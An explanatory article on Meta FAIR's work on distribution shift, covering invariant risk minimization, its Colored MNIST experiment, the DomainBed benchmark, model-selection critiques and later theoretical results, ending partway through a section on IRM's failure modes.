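# Meta FAIR's research on distribution shift: invariant risk minimization and DomainBed

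## Distribution shift and how invariant risk minimization works

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that reads scans accurately at the hospital that supplied its training data may make many more errors at a hospital with different scanners and patients. Performing well despite such a difference is called out-of-distribution generalization. Researchers at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a laboratory of the company now called Meta, and their co-authors produced two linked pieces of work on this problem. In 2019, David Lopez-Paz and three colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method meant to keep only the patterns that hold across different sources of data. In 2020, Lopez-Paz and one of those colleagues, Ishaan Gulrajani, built DomainBed, a test suite in which IRM and seven other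 specialised methods did no better than careful ordinary training.

Most machine-learning algorithms are built on the assumption that the data distribution does not change between training and use. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents pose no special problem, but requests from ordinary users do, because their words, constructions and sentence lengths differ from those of diplomats. Arjovsky adds that nobody can solve the problem without assumptions, because nothing learned from the old data will help if the new data are unrelated to them. Methods for handling distribution shift therefore depend largely on assumptions about what stays the same.

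### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with a thought experiment about a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, most cows appear in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in training but may not hold elsewhere.

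Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and adjusts the model until its average error, as measured by a loss function, is as low as possible. ERM has no way to distinguish the animal from the background, and it uses the background because doing so lowers the error. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the data separate. They assume that the data come from different environments, each a single source or condition of data collection, such as one camera or one country. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, and the instability is visible only if the two sets are kept apart. Datasets are commonly mixed in ways that destroy this information. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled their source material so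 that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

The aim is a low error in the worst environment. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average error on data from there. Arjovsky and colleagues look for the predictor whose highest risk is as low as possible:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise, including hypothetical ones (*Invariant Risk Minimization* mentions switching off the Sun). The training data come from only a few of the environments in this set.

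Of the four authors, Lopez-Paz was the one at FAIR in Paris. He joined Facebook in 2016, according to a short biography, Khipu's *David Lopez Paz*. Léon Bottou was based in New York, according to his staff page, Meta AI's *Leon Bottou*. He left the laboratory in February 2026 and is now at the Flatiron Institute. Martin Arjovsky was Bottou's doctoral student at New York University, and Gulrajani had also worked at FAIR. Lopez-Paz has since turned largely to language models. Both of his 2026 papers listed in ML Anthology's *Lopez-Paz, David* are about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training such a model.

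### An example with three numbers

The paper's Example 1 replaces pictures with three variables, so that a reader can check everything by hand:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, which is its cause, and $X_2$, which is its effect. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error, gives these results:

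| Inputs to the regression | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on X₁, 0.909 on X₂ | 0.048 on X₁, 0.952 on X₂ |

Only the regression on the cause alone gives the same coefficient in both environments. With both inputs, the weight on the effect is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which changes with the environment. This weight is large because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, whereas $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20. In training, using both inputs reduces the mean squared error from 10 and 20 with the cause alone to 0.909 and 0.952.

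If an environment sets $X_2$ to 1,000,000 instead of copying it from $Y$, a rule with a weight of 0.9 on $X_2$ predicts about 900,000. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is unaffected, and it is the only rule whose worst-case risk stays finite across the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues allow. These environments can change $X_1$ and $X_2$ in any way, but the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes must stay the same, and the noise in $Y$ must stay within a finite range.

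Existing methods fail to find the correct rule. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the weights for $\sigma^2 = 15$, which are 0.0625 on the cause, $X_1$, and 0.9375 on the effect, $X_2$. Robust optimisation minimises the error in the worst training environment. Under mild conditions this amounts to reweighting the environments, and any reweighting of these two gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. Techniques that match feature distributions, common in work on adapting a model to a new setting, keep features that have the same distribution in every environment, so they discard $X_1$, whose variance doubles from one environment to the other. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016, searches for a set of inputs whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. It rejects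 the correct rule because that rule's errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Invariant causal prediction is the closest predecessor of IRM, which takes from it the setting of several environments and the link between invariance and causation. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would work on images. The older method handles only linear models, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also assumes a meaningful causal graph among the observed variables, which images lack because pixels do not cause one another.

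### From the IRM objective to IRMv1

IRM splits a model in two. A representation $\Phi$ computes features from the input, and a final classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (The paper uses the word "classifier" for regression as well.) The pair is an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is the best possible one on top of $\Phi$ in every environment. IRM seeks the invariant predictor with the lowest training error:

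$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that inputs with the same features must have the same average label in every environment. Features that record a green background violate it if the share of green-background images labeled "cow" differs between countries.

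Solving this problem directly is impractical because each constraint contains its own optimisation, which the computer would have to repeat after every change to $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turn the constraints into a penalty. Training minimises the error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in each environment. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and invariance.

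An obvious candidate for that number is the squared distance between $w$ and the classifier that a separate regression would choose in that environment, but this distance can grow as the features approach the right ones. Example 1 shows how. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ controls how much of the effect gets through, and let $w$ read only the first feature. At $c = 0$ the distance is zero, as it should be. At $c = 0.01$ the regression compensates for the shrunken feature with a weight of 0.909 divided by 0.01, and the squared distance in the first environment exceeds 8,000. At $c = 1$ it is only 1.65. The penalty therefore rises as $c$ shrinks and drops to zero only when $c$ is exactly zero. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, reduces the penalty in small steps, so it would move $c$ away from zero.

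The authors' replacement uses the normal equations, which a least-squares solution must satisfy. It measures how badly $w$ violates them:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\right] \right\|^2.$$

For the same features, this equals $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. Both are smooth functions of $c$ with their minimum at $c = 0$.

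One loophole remains. If the representation shrinks by half and the classifier doubles, the predictions do not change, yet the new penalty falls to a quarter. Repeating the trick drives it to zero without making the model any more invariant. The authors close the loophole by fixing the classifier in advance, since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling of $w$. For linear predictors they prove that a single number is enough, and they choose 1.0. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier multiplies it by one. (Restricting $w$ to linear classifiers has a price, as the authors saw: some rules that are not truly invariant can also bring the penalty to zero.)

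It remains to test whether 1.0 is the best multiplier in each environment. If it is, a small change to it does not lower the error, so the derivative of the error with respect to $w$ is zero at that point. The square of this derivative is the penalty in IRMv1, the practical version of the method:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2.$$

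With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM. The derivative also makes sense for common classification losses, so the same formula works for neural networks. Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative would inflate the result, so the implementation multiplies derivatives from two separate random batches.

Example 1 allows a check by hand. For squared error, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write the condition for a zero penalty as

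$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Phi(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)\right] = 0.$$

If $\Phi = X_1$, the error $X_1 - Y$ is the noise in $Y$ with its sign reversed. That noise is independent of $X_1$, so the average is zero in both environments. For $\Phi = bX_2$, the variance of $X_2$ is $2\sigma^2 + 1$ and its covariance with $Y$ is $2\sigma^2$, so the condition becomes $b\,[(2\sigma^2+1)\,b - 2\sigma^2] = 0$. Apart from $b = 0$, the solution is $20/21$ (0.952) in the first environment and $40/41$ (0.976) in the second, so no non-zero $b$ satisfies the condition in both.

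Mixtures of the two inputs fail as well. For $\Phi = aX_1 + bX_2$ the condition becomes

$$\sigma^2\left[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\right] + b^2 = 0.$$

This can hold for two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b = 0$, and then $a$ must be 0 or 1. So the two rules that pass are $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and the useless rule that always predicts zero. The penalty is the same for both, but the error term is lower for $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which has half the mean squared error.

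The same arithmetic shows that $\lambda$ must be large for IRMv1 to favor the correct rule. The ERM rule, which puts a weight of 0.9375 on the effect, has a penalty of only about 0.17 over the two environments, and its training error is far lower than that of the correct rule. With the squared error halved, as Kamath and colleagues define it, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 82 before the correct rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM rule. The short program at the end of the IRM paper, which runs a version of Example 1, weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

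### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on enlarged versions of Example 1 with ten-dimensional causes and effects. Some versions also had a hidden variable that affected all the causes and effects, and some had scrambled inputs. IRM estimated the true weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. They used one of the three training environments to set $\lambda$.

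Their better-known experiment, Colored MNIST, uses images and neural networks. It labels digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flips a random 25% of the labels. Each image is then coloured red or green depending on the resulting label. Colour disagrees with that label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

The digit's shape thus agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and test data. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average in training, but 10% of the time in the test. A model that only minimises training error will rely on colour and fail badly when the correlation reverses. The table gives the mean accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues report over ten runs, in percent, with standard deviations.

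| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images, with no colour to see | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour (theoretical) | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing (theoretical) | 50 | 50 |

ERM behaved much as a colour-only rule would. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test, where it was six points below that of a network trained on images without colour. IRM still relied somewhat on colour, since its accuracy fell by four points between training and test. "Invariant Risk Minimization" shows the remaining lack of invariance mostly at the extremes of the model's output, where there are few examples, and suggests that the small sample may be the cause.

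The choice of $\lambda$ matters a good deal for reading these figures, because the test data helped to pick it, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. According to *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reused the code almost unchanged, the IRM settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which settled on a penalty weight of about 91,257. Kamath and colleagues report that the search selected the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The large penalty applied only after training step 190, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes.

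Someone without the test data would have struggled to find that penalty value. On held-out images from the training environments, a colour rule scores about 85% and a shape rule 75%, so choosing by accuracy there favours a weak penalty or none. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random and used squared error, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but picking the model with the best training objective would have given one that did worse in the test than always predicting zero. The same difficulty appears in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), where every method needed settings chosen on test-environment data to work on one variant of Colored MNIST. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes that way of choosing as the standard for the task. The 66.9% is best read as the accuracy IRMv1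 can reach when the penalty is chosen using test data.

Because the task is constructed, its designers know that colour is the spurious cue and that 75% is the highest accuracy possible without it, so they can measure fairly exactly how much of the cue a method has removed. The experiment shows that a gradient penalty can remove most of a dominant cue from a neural network, even though nobody tells the algorithm which cue to drop. It needs only two training environments to do this, fewer than the paper's guarantee for linear models would suggest.

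It is unclear how often real data look like this, and the design favours IRM in at least one respect. Colour predicts the label better than shape only because the makers flipped a quarter of the labels. Without the flips, shape alone would give perfect accuracy, and using colour would help ERM much less. The IRM paper ends with a dialogue in which two students, Eric and Irma, accept that ERM does well when some rule predicts the label perfectly, and suspect that most image classification with human-made labels comes close to that. The makers also kept the mix of digits and labels the same in every environment, and they acknowledge that this means methods that match feature distributions separately for each label could in principle solve the task equally well. Photographs from several hospitals or countries may differ in dozens of ways at once, and nothing ensures that spurious cues vary enough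 between the training environments to be detected. On the paper's web page, last edited in April 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues call making the idea work at scale "a thorny problem", but they think it is too early to give up on it.

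## DomainBed and the comparison with ordinary training

IRM joined more than thirty published algorithms for domain generalization, which means training on several environments to perform well on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reviewed a decade of this work and found the scores hard to compare. Papers used different datasets, networks and methods of model selection, which is the choice of training settings and of the final model from several candidates. Some papers did not explain how their authors chose the settings, so the authors may have used the test data. Because of these differences, a gain from a larger network or more careful tuning can easily be mistaken for a gain from a new training method.

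DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in response, trains every method under the same conditions. The first release had nine algorithms. Besides ERM and IRM, there were four that match the distributions of features across environments (DANN, C-DANN, MMD and CORAL, which matches their means and covariances). Group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from different environments, and MLDG rehearses the transfer from some training environments to others. The release included seven image datasets:

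| Dataset | What differs between environments | Environments | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label | 3 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits, from 0° to 75° | 6 | 10 |
| PACS | Style: photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 4 | 7 |
| VLCS | The collection a photograph comes from | 4 | 5 |
| OfficeHome | Style: art, clip art, product picture or photo | 4 | 65 |
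| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Style, from photos to quick drawings | 6 | 345 |

DomainBed trains on all but one environment and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each environment in turn. For every algorithm and test environment, it draws 20 random combinations of settings. It uses 80% of each environment's images for training and final evaluation and keeps 20% for choosing among the 20 combinations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that the error bars would include luck in the search, and trained 45,900 networks in total. For the five datasets of real images, each run started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet.

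### Three ways to choose a model

In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses settings by checking accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data. This isn't possible in domain generalization, because the test environment is unknown. Any method for choosing settings therefore depends on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. DomainBed includes three such methods.

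Selection on the training environments pools the held-out images from all of them and picks the model with the highest accuracy on those images. This makes sense if the test data are similar to the training data. Leave-one-environment-out selection trains a model without one of the training environments, measures its accuracy on that environment, and repeats this for each of the others. It then picks the settings with the best average accuracy and retrains on all the training environments. The assumption is that the training and test environments are drawn from one larger population, so that accuracy on one unfamiliar environment is good evidence of accuracy on another.

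The third rule selects the model that does best on held-out images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark a method, since a real user would not have those images. They include it to show what a method could achieve if someone knew how to tune it, and they allow only one evaluation per combination of settings, at the end of training. They recommend that researchers label such results clearly. Above all, they recommend that whoever proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its settings, because they consider an algorithm incomplete without such a rule. The IRM paper's Colored MNIST result does not meet that standard, because the penalty was chosen partly using test data.

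### Results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first published their results in a July 2020 preprint. A revised version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), appeared at the ICLR conference. It covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained models, and its scores differ slightly from the preprint's. The table gives accuracy in percent from both versions.

| Version and selection rule | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | CORAL, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
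|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| 2020, leave one out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| 2020, test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| 2021, training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| 2021, leave one out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| 2021, test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

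With selection on the training environments, no specialised method beat ERM's average by more than one point in either version. Most of IRM's deficit in the preprint comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, IRM was 0.7 points ahead. In the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extend the one-point claim to all three selection rules, but in their own table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-out selection. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and they advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL. CORAL's small lead is unreliable. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods, they were about level on OfficeHome, and on Terra Incognita CORAL scored 41.6% against ERM's 49.0%.

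The averages near 52% on Colored MNIST combine very different results from three test environments, which *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists separately. In the two where colour usually agrees with the label, ERM and IRM both score between 71% and 74%. In the third, where colour usually disagrees, ERM scores 10.0% and IRM 10.2%, which is what a rule based on colour alone would get. So IRM, with settings chosen on the training environments, did not prevent reliance on colour, the cue it was designed to remove.

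Selection on the test environment changes this. If IRM again scored about 73% in the two easier environments, its average of 70.2% in the preprint implies about 65% in the reversed one, and the same arithmetic gives ERM about 30%. The 20 candidates therefore included good settings for IRM, but accuracy on the training environments could not identify them. IRM did not keep this advantage across the other six datasets, where it averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%, even with selection on the test environment.

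### Why ERM did so well

ERM also scored well compared with results in earlier papers. On PACS, the preprint reports 85.7% for ERM and 84.5% for the best earlier result it lists. A newer method had reached 87.8% on PACS by the time the conference version appeared, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz narrowed their claim to ERM's average over several datasets. That average was 81.9%, compared with 81.6% when averaging the best published result for each dataset.

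Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes: a larger network, randomly altered training images (crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. The conference version tests two of these. Moving from the 18-layer ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, while altering the images added only about half a point. They conjecture that a pretrained network's accuracy in new environments depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet. They attribute the close results of so many rivals to the fact that most have settings that turn them into something like ERM, such as a penalty weight near zero, and the search can select those.

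Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, looked for measurements that predict when ERM will succeed in a new environment. The natural candidate was the theory of Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds a model's error in a new environment by its training error plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. Across many ERM models trained on three datasets, this theory did not closely explain the results. They found better predictors in measures related to Fisher information (roughly, how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights), the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions. No theory yet explains why these work. The poor fit of Ben-David's theory also weakens the case for selecting models on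 the training environments, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had justified with a bound of the same kind.

According to "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", a claim that some algorithm does not beat ERM holds only for a particular set of datasets, networks and tuning rules. The paper leaves readers to judge whether those choices are relevant. Better implementations of rival methods might still beat ERM.

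### Do the datasets punish spurious correlations?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question how realistic their own datasets are, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more realistic tasks. IRM was built for cases where the relation between images and labels changes across environments, but they note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment probably changes only what the images look like.

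Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this distinction into two measures. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, such as a background colour, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the test. Let $S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $T$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

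The first, diversity shift, is large when the test data contain features absent from training, as when a model trained on photos is tested on sketches. The second, correlation shift, is large when features found in both training and test data predict different labels in each. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test, diversity shift is zero, because red and green occur in both, and correlation shift is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities from the features of a network trained to tell the environments apart, and their estimate of correlation shift for this case is 0.67.

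By these measures, PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita consist almost entirely of diversity shift. Removing spurious correlations can help little on such datasets, so DomainBed's averages are weak evidence about how well IRM does its intended job. But Ye and colleagues also tested IRM on datasets where correlation shift dominates. On Colored MNIST, with settings chosen on the test environment, IRM scored 60.2% and ERM 29.9%. On a modified version of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, IRM scored 85.4% and ERM 87.2%. On NICO, which contains photos of animals and vehicles in varied settings, IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%, a difference smaller than the error bars. The choice of datasets therefore explains only part of IRM's poor results.

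A broader version of the objection concerns "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the new one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a dataset with this pattern cannot test robustness to spurious correlations, because a model that exploits every correlation in the training data also does well on the test data. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited show the pattern.

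Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of this kind of failure. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

The audit also covered WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that comes closer to the tasks Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wanted. On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, Ye and colleagues measured 95.0% for IRM and 94.7% for ERM, a gap smaller than IRM's standard error of 0.4. They classify Camelyon17 as another case of diversity shift, so natural data do not necessarily provide the kind of shift needed to test IRM.

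Averages may also hide harmful correlations that the datasets do contain. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which better training accuracy predicts worse test accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of a test set, so they are hard to dismiss as rare exceptions. But because the method searches for such images, it cannot establish how often a user would encounter them.

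### Pretraining and the tuning budget

DomainBed's networks were pretrained on ImageNet before they were trained on any of the training environments. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked whether this pretraining leaks information about the test environments. They compared ERM training of the whole network with training only the last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer did better, 67.9% against 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look least like ImageNet, it did far worse, 45.9% against 77.1%. Some of the test scores therefore reflect ImageNet pretraining more than anything learned from the training environments.

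Yu and colleagues then started from networks pretrained on images without labels, and used two test environments at a time if the dataset had enough. Several rankings changed, but IRM stayed below ERM even with much of the overlap with ImageNet removed. Its average was 0.2 points lower with each of the two new starting networks, compared with 2.1 points lower under the old protocol (67.5% against 69.6%, on a slightly different set of datasets). The overlap may have exaggerated IRM's disadvantage.

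The tuning budget may also put methods with extra settings, such as IRM's penalty weight, at a disadvantage, because they have more combinations to cover with the same 20 draws. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that more than 20 draws did not significantly improve results. The budget was not the obstacle on Colored MNIST, since 20 draws were enough to find good IRM settings when test data guided the choice. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can still favor a method unfairly, because they choose the range from which the software draws and can narrow it after seeing test results. In their experiments, choosing settings by test accuracy raised scores by up to 1.3 points, more than most of the differences between methods in DomainBed's tables.

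### What has beaten plain ERM since

The clearest gains have come from averaging network weights, with no invariance penalty. *SWAD* (2021) introduced a method that averages a network's weights over many steps of a single training run. The method aims for a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, in the hope that a change in the data will also affect it less. SWAD came first under every protocol in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. It scored 72.9% against ERM's 69.6% under the old protocol and led by 3.3 and 2.0 points under the new ones.

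Averaging also works across separate runs. A technique called model soups takes the 20 networks from a DomainBed search and averages their weights, where the usual procedure would keep only the best one. One might expect the average of two neural networks to be useless. It works when the networks $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ satisfy a condition called linear mode connectivity, for every $t$ between 0 and 1:

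$$\text{acc}\big((1-t)\,\theta_a + t\,\theta_b\big) \;\gtrsim\; (1-t)\,\text{acc}(\theta_a) + t\,\text{acc}(\theta_b).$$

A blend of the two networks is at least about as accurate on the test data as their individual accuracies would suggest. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights often meet this condition.

*Model Ratatouille* (2022), by Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues including Bottou and Lopez-Paz, took the idea further. The method trains copies of one pretrained network on several other tasks, trains each copy on the target task, and averages the resulting networks. Training on other tasks first makes the copies more varied, and averaging varied networks cancels more of their individual errors. The method set a new record on DomainBed. On OfficeHome it reached 73.5%, compared with 72.8% for model soups and 66.5% for ERM in DomainBed's conference version.

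Larger pretrained models have raised scores further, provided that later training preserves what they learned in pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) used a CLIP model trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs. They divided the test images by how closely the model associated each one with its correct label before further training. The table gives average accuracy in percent on DomainBed's five real-image datasets.

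| Method | All images | Well matched beforehand | Poorly matched beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP model with no further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SWAD | 72.2 | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Plain ERM made the CLIP model worse. CLIPood, the best single method in the comparison, keeps the trained model close to the original by averaging their weights and using CLIP's text encoder to guide its outputs. It still scores almost 19 points below the last row on the poorly matched images. On all of Terra Incognita it scores 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for training that includes the test environment. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalize.

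IRM still shows no clear advantage over ERM in comparisons from 2026. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 81.1% for IRM on PACS, 83.8% for ERM and 87.3% for GMoE, a network that sends different inputs through different specialised parts. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the pretrained features fixed, so that differences in score come from the training objective. IRM and ERM tie at 62.2% on PACS in this test and differ by less than half a point on VLCS and OfficeHome. The paper's own method, which also looks for causal features, improves on the baselines by 2.1 to 4.2 points on the three datasets. This is some evidence that a different method can succeed at what IRM set out to do, although fixing the features keeps all these scores well below those of fully trained networks.

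## Mathematical results on when the method works and fails

IRM relies on the inference that a predictor that is invariant across a few training environments should also be invariant in unseen ones. Arjovsky and colleagues proved this for linear models, provided there are enough training environments and they vary sufficiently. Later theorists showed that this requirement is demanding and that IRMv1 can fail on problems that exact IRM solves.

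### The original guarantee

In the setting of the IRM paper's Theorem 9, the label is a linear function of hidden variables $Z_1$ plus independent noise, $Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e$. The model receives only a linear mixture of $Z_1$ with other variables, $Z_2$, whose correlation with the noise can change from one environment to the next. ERM uses $Z_2$ because it carries information about the noise. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning how many independent directions of the input it keeps. If a representation gives an invariant predictor across at least

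$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments, that predictor is invariant across all environments.

For $d = 10$ and $r = 5$, the formula gives 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 environments. (The formal definition of "sufficiently different" uses a strict inequality, which would raise the number to eight.) For a representation that keeps only one direction, the formula gives 19. It gives three for Example 1, which has one cause and one effect, although two environments are enough to single out the correct rule there. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason. They suspect that two environments suffice whenever only the causal features can give matching average labels in both.

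The environments must differ enough to be in linear general position, which means that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e]$, one from each environment, span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Splitting one dataset randomly in half does not help, because both halves produce the same vector. Each environment that adds a new direction removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions.

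Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend this argument to neural networks, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of the condition and prove that it usually holds, as they had in the linear case. IRM therefore had no guarantee for the models it was designed for.

### More spurious features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied classification with a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two groups of features:

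$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean and variance of the environmental features $z_e$ change. The model's input is a function of both groups that loses no information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the training objective.

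If that function is linear, the correct predictor is the optimum of IRM if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features has the same best classifier in every training environment. A small example shows how. Take two environmental features with variance 1 and two training environments, where their means are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each feature alone changes its relation to the label, but their sum has mean 3 (times the label) and variance 2 in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Now add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common. The best classifiers have these error rates:

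| Features used | Both training environments | New environment with the environmental means reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum of the environmental features | 1.7% | 98.3% |
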